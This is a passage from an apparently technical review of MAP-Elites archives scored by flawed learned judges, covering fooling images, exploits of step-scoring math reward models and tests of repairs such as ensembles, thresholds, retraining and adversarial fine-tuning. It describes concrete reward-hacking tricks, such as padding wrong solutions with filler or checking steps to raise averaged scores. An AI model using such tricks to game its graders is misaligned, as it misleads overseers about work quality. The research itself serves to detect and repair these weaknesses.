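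Even with a deceptive score, the QD-score predicted success poorly. Of the MAP-Elites versions, the one with cells for direction had the highest QD-score and the one with cells for stopping points had the lowest, but both solved 86.8% of the mazes. Feiden and Garcke explain that direction cells let many agents gather near the exit, which raises the QD-score without making any agent more likely to reach the exit.

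### Choosing from the archive with another test

An archive helps most against a wrong score when the user can test the elites another way. If one elite fails the test, another may still pass.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, showed how well this can work. They used a simulator to fill an archive with about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. The score was walking speed, and the six descriptors measured how much of the time each leg touched the ground. They then damaged the real robot, which made many of the recorded speeds wrong. The robot looked for a new gait as follows:

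1. Choose a gait that the archive predicts will be fast, or one whose speed is still uncertain.
2. Try it on the ground and measure the speed.
3. Correct the prediction for that gait and for gaits with similar descriptors.
4. Stop once a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. Otherwise repeat.

The undamaged robot needed a median of 3 trials, and the damaged robot needed 8, which took about a minute. With one leg missing, a standard hand-designed gait reached only 0.04 metres per second, while the gait chosen from the archive reached a median of 0.21. With two legs missing, the speeds were 0.05 and 0.17. A standard search through all 36 of the gait's settings, without the archive, found no working controllers.

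So few trials were enough because the simulator's errors varied with the descriptors. If a gait that relies on the missing leg fails, other gaits that rely on it will probably fail too, and the robot can rule them out without trying them. The remaining fast gaits were in the part of the archive that used that leg least. The damage also came after the search had ended, so the search could not collect gaits that exploited the simulator's new errors.

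A poetry archive differs in both respects. The judge makes its errors during the search, and the replacement rule favours poems that benefit from them. The errors also need not vary with genre or tone. If a reader rejects a dark hymn because of its flattering last line, a happy haiku may be just as likely to end the same way.

### How many elites are worth testing?

The value of the alternatives depends on whether exploits are shared. Suppose each elite has a 0.8 chance of owing its place to an exploit, and the user has a reliable test. If the exploits arise independently, the chance that at least one of ten elites is honest is

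$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

If one shared exploit has a 0.8 chance of taking all ten cells and otherwise takes none, the chance that at least one cell escapes it is 0.2, which is no better than testing a single winner.

Most archives probably fall somewhere in between. As an example, suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a shared exploit has taken every cell. If it hasn't, each elite has an independent 0.6 chance of containing an exploit of its own. Any one elite is still exploited with a chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, but the odds for a group change:

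| Elites tested | All exploits independent | Half chance of a shared exploit | One shared exploit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In the mixed case, testing 100 elites is barely better than testing ten. If the first ten all fail, a shared exploit has almost certainly spread through the archive, and the user would do better to change the judge or start a new search than to test the other 90.

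The user could also get alternatives by running ten separate searches for one winner, each with a tenth of the budget. An exploit could not then spread from one search to another by inheritance, as it can between cells in an archive. But the searches would have the same judge and could discover the same exploit independently. They could also return ten very similar poems, which an archive with sound descriptors would prevent.

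An archive's variety is a clear advantage when an exact test removes wrong answers during the search. *EliteReplay* (2026) compares an archive with plain repeated sampling on 1,000 questions. Each method had 72,000 attempts, and both collections contained only verified solutions. For the 547 questions with at least two solutions in each collection, two solutions drawn from the archive used different strategies, as measured by code structure, 66.2% of the time, compared with 45.5% for plain sampling. A high score from a learned judge could not get an incorrect program into either collection, so the result provides little evidence about how varied an archive's legitimate items would be if exploits could compete with them.

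### How independent is the second test?

The calculation of odds assumes a test that does not share the judge's errors, and a different learned model may not meet that condition. Shihab and Afrin took the exploits they had found against one judge, based on a Qwen model, and rescored them with a judge from RLHFlow. The second judge also scored the wrong solution above the correct one in every case, so a user who kept whichever solution it scored higher would have been wrong every time. The effects on the RLHFlow judge were small, with a largest gain of 0.005 in a search aimed at it directly, so a user who ignored tiny differences would have avoided most of these mistakes. Of the exploits found against the RLHFlow judge, 93% also worked on the Qwen-based judge.

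The alternative is to test the elites against something that played no part in the search. *DEI* (2026) does this for warriors, small programs that fight each other in a computer's memory. The score that decides which warrior holds a cell changes during the search. *DEI* measures quality separately, by having the warriors fight a fixed group of human-written opponents that don't count toward that score. A warrior that wins its cell by exploiting a weakness peculiar to its opponents in the search gains nothing from that weakness here, unless the human-written opponents share it.

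## Which repairs have been tested, and what can an archive prove about a repaired judge?

One repair is to add a second judge, but this helps only if the exploits don't fool both. Nguyen and colleagues tested how often their pictures fooled another image classifier. They also tried combining several classifiers, and retraining one on the pictures that had fooled it. Most later tests of repairs use card decks, mazes or mathematics problems, because a program can measure true quality in those domains.

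### Fooling a second classifier

The researchers first used pairs of networks with the same architecture that differed only in their random initialization. They evolved pictures against each network and showed them to the other. They then repeated the test with AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures.

| Test | Same top label from both | Same label, both above 99% |
|---|---|---|
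| Two ImageNet networks, same architecture | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| Two MNIST networks, same architecture | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| Pictures evolved against GoogLeNet, shown to AlexNet | 20.7% | – |
| Pictures evolved against AlexNet, shown to GoogLeNet | 17.3% | – |

Two networks with nothing in common would rarely pick the same label out of 1,000 classes, so even 17% agreement means that the two networks responded to some of the same features.

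When the two ImageNet networks agreed on a label, the network used in the search was more confident than the other in 96.6% of cases. The optimiser's curse would produce this pattern, because a search selects errors that only its own judge makes, as well as errors that other judges share.

A user could therefore remove many fooling pictures from a finished archive by requiring high confidence from a second network. But requiring 99% confidence would also reject most real photographs.

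### Three classifiers in one score

A picture that has already fooled one network may, by chance, fail to fool another. But if both networks contribute to the score, the search can select pictures that fool both. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, its close relative CaffeNet, and GoogLeNet, scoring each picture by the average of the three networks' confidences.

After 4,000 generations, the search had found pictures with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. All three networks must have been fairly confident about each of these pictures, because even if two were 100% confident, the third had to be at least 70% confident for the average to reach 90%.

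The ensemble's median confidence over all classes was 65.2%, compared with 88.11% for AlexNet alone after 5,000 generations. The ensemble was harder to fool, but its median could still include many cases in which only two of the three networks were fooled. Confidences of 0.98, 0.98 and 0 average 0.65, and such a split could easily occur when two of the networks are closely related.

Using the lowest confidence as the score would give such a picture a 0, but it would not stop a search that can raise all three confidences together. Freiberger and colleagues raised ten CLIP scores together by maximising the lowest one.

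*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* proposes judging text with an ensemble of language models, in the hope that their blind spots are uncorrelated. It also suggests using human feedback to train the judge to recognise texts that exploit it. The researchers tested neither idea. The three image classifiers had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, and language models trained on much the same web pages could similarly share errors.

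Researchers still use these attacks to test classifiers. *SPOOF* (2025) re-implements both of the original evolutionary searches and measures the fraction of target classes for which they fool the classifier within a fixed number of queries. With 90% confidence as the threshold for fooling, the figure for the ensemble is 23.1%.

### Retraining on the fooling pictures

Nguyen and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for fooling pictures. For handwritten digits, they added 6,000 fooling pictures to the 60,000 training images and trained a second network. They then evolved new pictures against that network, added 1,000 of them to the training set, and trained a third. They repeated this until they had 15 networks.

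The retraining didn't help for long. The median confidence for newly evolved pictures was 97.42% with the second network. It dropped to 72.52% with the fourth and 76.13% with the seventh, but rose to 99.15% with the fifteenth. By then, fooling pictures made up about a quarter of the training set. The networks' error rate on real digits stayed close to 1% throughout.

A single round of retraining worked much better on ImageNet. The researchers put 9,000 fooling pictures in the extra class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class. A new search against the retrained network reached a median confidence of 11.7%, down from 88.1%. The network's error rate on the original photographs did not change.

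Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN pictures are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. They tested what the retrained network had learned by showing it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder. It put 45 of them in the class for fooling pictures, although it had never seen CPPN pictures like them. The network had partly learned to recognise the style of the image generator.

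This would be a serious problem in an archive of CPPN pictures, because the judge might give a convincing butterfly a low score for the same reason it gives a low score to a meaningless pattern. The drop to 11.7% also doesn't show that the new elites were any more recognisable, because each cell still keeps its highest-scoring picture, however low the score. With only one round on ImageNet, the experiment cannot show whether later searches would have recovered, as they did on the digits.

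*Fitted Learning* (2016) changes the classifier's output layer instead of adding fooling pictures to its training set. In 200 trials on digits, a network trained to generate fooling pictures succeeded every time against an ordinary classifier but 47% of the time against the altered one. Both classifiers were about 99% accurate on real digits. The ordinary classifier also labelled random noise as an 8 more than 60% of the time, while the altered one never labelled noise as a digit.

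The attack had full access to the altered classifier, while MAP-Elites uses only the classifier's scores, so the classifier might be harder to fool in an archive. But the attack's 47% success rate is still high for a judge that has to withstand a long search in every cell.

### A threshold in place of a maximum

Another option is to change the replacement rule and leave the judge as it is. The archive could require a minimum score and keep the first item that reaches it in each cell. Scoring above the minimum would then give an item no advantage.

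In the earlier model of normally distributed quality and error, with $\sigma = 1$, suppose one candidate in ten passes the threshold. The first to pass has an expected error of 1.24, however long the search runs. The best-scored of 100 candidates has an expected error of 1.77, and the best of 10,000 has 2.72. But expected true quality always equals expected error in this model, so the threshold lowers both by the same amount.

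The threshold is more useful against a rare exploit with a very large effect. Suppose nine honest poems and one degenerate poem compete for the same cell, all ten pass the threshold, and the degenerate poem has the highest score. Ordinary MAP-Elites will keep the degenerate poem. The threshold rule keeps the first poem that passes, so if the ten arrive in random order, it keeps the degenerate poem only one time in ten. The exploit also spreads less, because the degenerate poem's offspring cannot replace an honest poem that has already passed.

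None of this helps if nearly everything that passes is an exploit. AlexNet often scored evolved patterns higher than real photographs, so even the first picture to pass a strict threshold would probably be a meaningless pattern.

Little experimental evidence supports thresholds on a learned judge. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports that its archive outperformed diversity-seeking searches even when those searches had quality filters. However, the comparison uses the QD-score, which favours a method that maximises the judge's scores.

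A pass mark is easier to trust when the test is exact. In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) fill an archive with mazes that differ in their number of walls and in the length of a trained agent's path. A maze scores 1 if it has a solution and 0 if it doesn't, so the search can't raise the score of a maze that is already solvable.

### Fresh evaluations during the search

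People could also rate some of the elites during the search, and the researchers could retrain the judge on those ratings. This would take much less human effort than Picbreeder, whose users had to look at every generation.

Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding*, tested a similar idea with simulated games in place of human ratings. Hearthstone is an online card game in which each player brings a deck of 30 cards. The score was the average difference between the two players' remaining health at the end of a game, and the descriptors were the length of the games and the number of cards in hand. Measuring one deck took 200 games, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the results:

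1. Play 200 games with each of a set of random decks.
2. Train the network on the results.
3. Run a full MAP-Elites search in which the network supplies every score and descriptor.
4. Play 200 games with each of the elites from that search.
5. Enter the elites into a second archive according to their measured results, add those results to the training data, and return to step 2.

The researchers expected the first searches to find decks that the network overrates. Playing these decks reveals the errors, and retraining corrects them. The network's predictions also never determine which deck holds a cell in the second archive, the one the user receives.

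| Method | Cells filled | QD-score from played games |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites without a learned model | 14.4% | 137 |
| Neural network trained once on 10,000 random decks | 21.6% | 195 |
| Linear model, retrained during the search | 27.9% | 276 |
| Neural network, retrained during the search | 31.9% | 339 |

Even a simple linear model did better with retraining than the neural network did without it. Most of the improvement came from filling more cells. Dividing the QD-score by the coverage suggests the retrained network's elites were also about 18% better on average than the fixed network's. These gains are real in the simulator, since every score in the table comes from played games.

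Zhang and colleagues then used the network from a completed run in a new search, without further training. This worked better than retraining from scratch during the search. The most important requirement is therefore that the training data include decks selected by earlier searches, because random decks rarely reveal the errors that a search will exploit.

The trained network was still too inaccurate to fill an archive by itself. When the researchers played the elites it had selected and filed them again, only 3% stayed in their predicted cells, although the average move was just 2.45 cells. Elites often landed in the same cell, and 44% of them survived in the new archive.

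Starting each search on the network with an empty archive also helped. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) explains that the network changes after each round of training, so successive searches tend to fill different cells of the final archive.

For poems, a human rating would have to replace the 200 games. Ten rounds with the 25-cell poetry archive would require up to 250 ratings, far fewer than if people rated every candidate. Bhatt and colleagues divide the archive into regions and evaluate one randomly chosen elite from each, which would reduce the number further. However, human ratings would probably be noisier than the average of 200 games, since raters disagreed about the opinions and stories.

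### When the check is exact but the answer is wrong

Mathematics problems allow a program to do some of the judging. In *DéjàQ*, each item in the archive is a problem with a stored answer, and its setting, such as science or the environment, decides its cell. The language model in training attempts the problem several times, and the program compares its answers with the stored one. If $p$ is the share that match, the score is roughly

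$$s = p\,(1 - p)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model is right half the time. Problems that the model always or never solves score 0, because the model would learn nothing from them.

The comparison is exact, but the stored answer may be wrong. The same language model creates new problems by rewriting old ones. One kind of rewrite changes only the setting and keeps the old answer. Others add irrelevant sentences, or change the mathematics so that the model has to work out a new answer. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to estimate how many of the resulting problems were invalid:

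| Rewrites used | Model before training | Model after training |
|---|---|---|
| Setting only | 22.2% | 35.7% |
| All three kinds | 43.7% | 36.6% |

Before training, problems with higher scores were less likely to be invalid, so the score helped to filter out faulty ones. After training, higher-scoring problems were more likely to be invalid. For example, a valid problem that the trained model solves 95% of the time would score 0.0475. A faulty problem whose stored answer matches half of the model's attempts would score 0.25, so the archive would keep the faulty one if both competed for the same cell. The researchers suspect that as the model improved, it became harder to produce new problems that were both correct and difficult, so a larger share of the high-scoring problems were faulty.

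*DéjàQ* limits the damage by occasionally replacing a few elites with clean problems from the original set and choosing heavily rewritten problems as parents less often. In a separate test, chains of ten rewrites did not significantly raise the share of invalid problems. But those chains involved no selection, so they don't show what happens when faulty problems score higher and have more offspring.

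### Visited, exploited and repaired cells

An archive can also help repair a judge by deliberately collecting its errors. Shihab and Afrin did this with 25 cells of misleading edits to mathematics solutions. The edits include adding confident but empty conclusions or unnecessary checking steps, using formal language, changing the final number, and repeating the wrong answer.

If someone finds such errors in most cells and trains the judge to avoid them, it is tempting to conclude that the judge is now mostly safe. Shihab and Afrin show why this doesn't follow. They distinguish three measures, each a fraction of the $M$ cells in the archive:

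- Visited coverage counts the cells in which the search has scored at least one edit.
- Exploited coverage counts the cells in which it has found an edit that makes the answer wrong and raises the score.
- Repaired coverage counts the cells in which, after repair, no possible edit can gain more than a stated amount $\varepsilon$.

A search might visit all 25 cells and find exploits in ten of them. The other 15 may still have exploits that the search missed. Repaired coverage is zero until someone proves a limit for at least one cell. In practice, researchers can only attack the repaired judge again from new starting points and check for anything above $\varepsilon$. A failed attack is evidence that the cell is safe, but weaker than the proof the theorem requires.

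### What repaired coverage guarantees

Let $g(c)$ be the largest possible gain from an exploit in cell $c$ before the repair, and $g'(c)$ the largest afterwards. Suppose that the repaired cells make up a fraction $\rho$ of the archive, and that no gain in them exceeds $\varepsilon$. Among the unrepaired cells, let $U$ be the largest gain before the repair and $\zeta$ the largest amount by which the repair makes any of them worse. Then:

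$$\max_c g'(c) \le \max\{\varepsilon,\; U + \zeta\}$$

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_c g'(c) \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)(U+\zeta)$$

In addition, the fraction of cells with a gain above $\varepsilon$ is at most $1 - \rho$.

Suppose a repair covers 24 of 25 cells with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and does not worsen the remaining cell, which has a possible gain of 0.60. The average gain over the archive is then at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.60 ≈ 0.043, and at most one cell exceeds 0.02, but the gain in that cell can still be 0.60.

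Higher repaired coverage lowers the limit on the average and on the number of bad cells, but it cannot by itself lower the limit on the worst cell. To prove this, Shihab and Afrin imagine an archive in which every cell has the same largest gain. If a perfect repair removes the exploits from all the cells but one, the worst gain does not change, no matter how many cells the archive has.

An artificial grid of 576 cells illustrates the result. Every gain in the grid is known, and the largest is scaled to 1. MAP-Elites explores the grid, and a simulated repair lowers the gain in every visited cell to 0.0167.

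| Evaluations | Repaired coverage | Worst remaining gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 |

At 96% coverage, the worst gain is 0.616, because the search has not yet reached one of the bad cells. If the worst gain fell in proportion to coverage, it would be about 0.06. Between 55% and 82% coverage, the repair removes the exploits from more than 150 cells, but the worst gain doesn't change. The grid has no real judge, so it only illustrates the theorem and can't show how well training would repair one.

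### When a limit on the worst case is possible

A limit on the worst case also requires that the judge's errors vary smoothly, so that similar edits have similar gains, and that every possible edit lie close to one the researchers have tested.

Write $d$ for the distance between two edits, including the problems to which they belong, and suppose that the gain changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. Let $B$ be the set of tested edits, each with a gain of at most $\varepsilon$ after the repair. The covering radius $r(B)$ is the greatest distance from any possible edit to the nearest tested one. Then no edit can gain more than

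$$\varepsilon + L\,r(B)$$

Any edit lies within $r(B)$ of a tested edit. The tested edit gains at most $\varepsilon$, and moving that distance adds at most $L\,r(B)$, so no edit gains more than $\varepsilon + L\,r(B)$.

Shihab and Afrin put values from their archive into this formula, using $L = 0.46$ and assuming a repair would achieve $\varepsilon = 0.02$. When they counted only the 5, 10, 15 or 20 worst cells as tested, at least one whole kind of edit was still missing, so the covering radius stayed at 1 and the result was always 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48. With all 25 cells, the radius became 0 and the result fell to 0.02.

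These values are not guarantees. The steepest change observed was 0.46, so the true $L$ may be larger. Testing one edit per cell also doesn't cover every edit, because two edits of the same kind and size can have very different wording.

The smoothness condition looks especially hard to meet for creative writing. If adding one flattering line to a poem raises its score by three points, $L$ is large under any distance measure that treats the two versions as close. The tested poems would then have to lie extremely close together for the limit to be useful.

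### Averages and padding

Shihab and Afrin's Qwen-based judge scores each step of a solution, and the user must combine the step scores into a single score. The search found 44 exploits when the combined score was the average of the step scores, and one exploit when it was the lowest step score.

The reason is simple algebra. Suppose a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and someone appends $m$ steps with an average of $\bar u$. The overall average changes by

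$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r)$$

Extra steps raise the average if they score better than the existing ones, but they can never raise the lowest score, because the lowest-scoring step is still there.

Suppose a judge scores the steps of a correct solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, for an average of 0.85. An edit makes the last step wrong, and the judge lowers that step's score to 0.2, so the average falls to 0.70. If the edit also adds eight harmless checking steps that score 0.95 each, the average rises to 0.87, and the wrong solution beats the correct one. If each solution is scored by its lowest-scoring step instead, the correct solution still wins by 0.8 to 0.2.

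The added steps didn't need to be deceptive. In a control experiment, Shihab and Afrin changed the final number and added either meaningless filler or a restatement of the goal. All 47 exploits they found used one of these two kinds of padding, and none came from the three other kinds of edit, which damaged the reasoning without adding padding. Averaging could cause the same problem in a judge that grades a story paragraph by paragraph, because ten polished paragraphs could outweigh an ending that makes no sense.

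Using the lowest step score is only a partial defence, because an edit can rewrite the lowest-scoring step, and a judge may also give every wrong step a high score. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the search found 41 exploits with the average and 19 with the minimum. The minimum mainly made the exploits smaller, reducing the largest gain from 0.232 to 0.020. With the RLHFlow judge, the search found more exploits with the minimum (675) than with the average (645), although the gains were tiny. Using the minimum also means that one undeserved low mark can give a good solution a low score.

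### Before and after a repair

To repair the Qwen-based judge, Shihab and Afrin used adversarial fine-tuning, which means training a judge further on examples that fool it. Each training pair consists of a correct solution $x$ and an edited version $x'$ that is wrong. The main version of the method adds a penalty for each pair to the ordinary training loss:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; s(x') - s(x) + 0.10\bigr)$$

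If the correct solution scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.87, the penalty is 0.12. It falls to zero once the wrong solution scores at least 0.10 below the correct one. The ordinary loss is meant to limit changes in the judge's behaviour on unedited solutions.

With an earlier version of the repair that lacked the margin and the ordinary loss, the number of exploits fell from 44 to 1 on the first set of problems and from 41 to 0 on MATH-500. But the attacks before and after the repair did not match exactly, so the researchers ran a more careful comparison with the main version.

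They split the problems into 53 for the repair and 54 for the evaluation, and ran the same attack on the evaluation problems before and after the repair. They also repaired copies of the judge with exploits from other sources, including random edits, a systematic pass through all 25 cells, and a search for only the strongest exploits.

| Source of the training pairs | Evaluation problems with an exploit | Average gain per problem |
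|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8 of 54 | 0.021 |
| Archive | 2 to 4 of 54 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Random edits | 2 of 54 | 0.004 to 0.005 |
| Systematic pass | 2 of 54 | 0.004 to 0.005 |
| Strongest exploits only | 2 of 54 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary solutions only | 8 of 54 | 0.021 |

Training on exploits from any source repaired much of the judge's weakness, while further training on ordinary solutions changed nothing. The archive's exploits worked no better than the others, even though the archive supplied 20 training pairs and the other sources only 13 each. Shihab and Afrin conclude that the improvement came from adversarial fine-tuning, not the archive's diversity. They claim only that the archive is useful as an organised record of where the judge fails.

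The experiment gave diversity little chance to help. All 20 exploits from the archive were of one kind, a wrong answer followed by unnecessary checking steps. If a judge had five unrelated weaknesses, training against the strongest exploit might fix only one of them, while training against an archive could fix more. The grid also had only 25 cells, so random edits were enough to reach most of it.

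Repairing the judge by training it on the archive's exploits cut the average gain by 57% to 72%, but it cut the largest gain by only 36% to 47%, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. A user who checked only the average would miss that a wrong solution could still gain up to about two thirds as much as before.

The repaired judge was also more likely to score a random correct solution above a random corrupted one, with the probability rising from 0.884 to between 0.915 and 0.935. But its scores became less accurate as probabilities, because it now scored both kinds of solution too high. In an archive, such a judge might choose better elites but inflate the QD-score, so comparing QD-scores before and after a repair would be misleading.

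A broken test can also look like a successful repair. When Shihab and Afrin tried a third judge, Skywork-o1, their software couldn't read its step scores and recorded zero for every solution. Because no edit could raise the recorded score, the judge appeared to have no exploits. They discarded the result and recommend checking that the software reproduces a judge's known scores before counting its exploits.

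Shihab and Afrin tested the repaired judge with the same kinds of edit they had used before the repair. They also tried new wording, but it produced so few exploits against the original judge that the repair had little to improve. They have not yet run a search that can invent new kinds of edit, such as one in which a language model rewrites poems.
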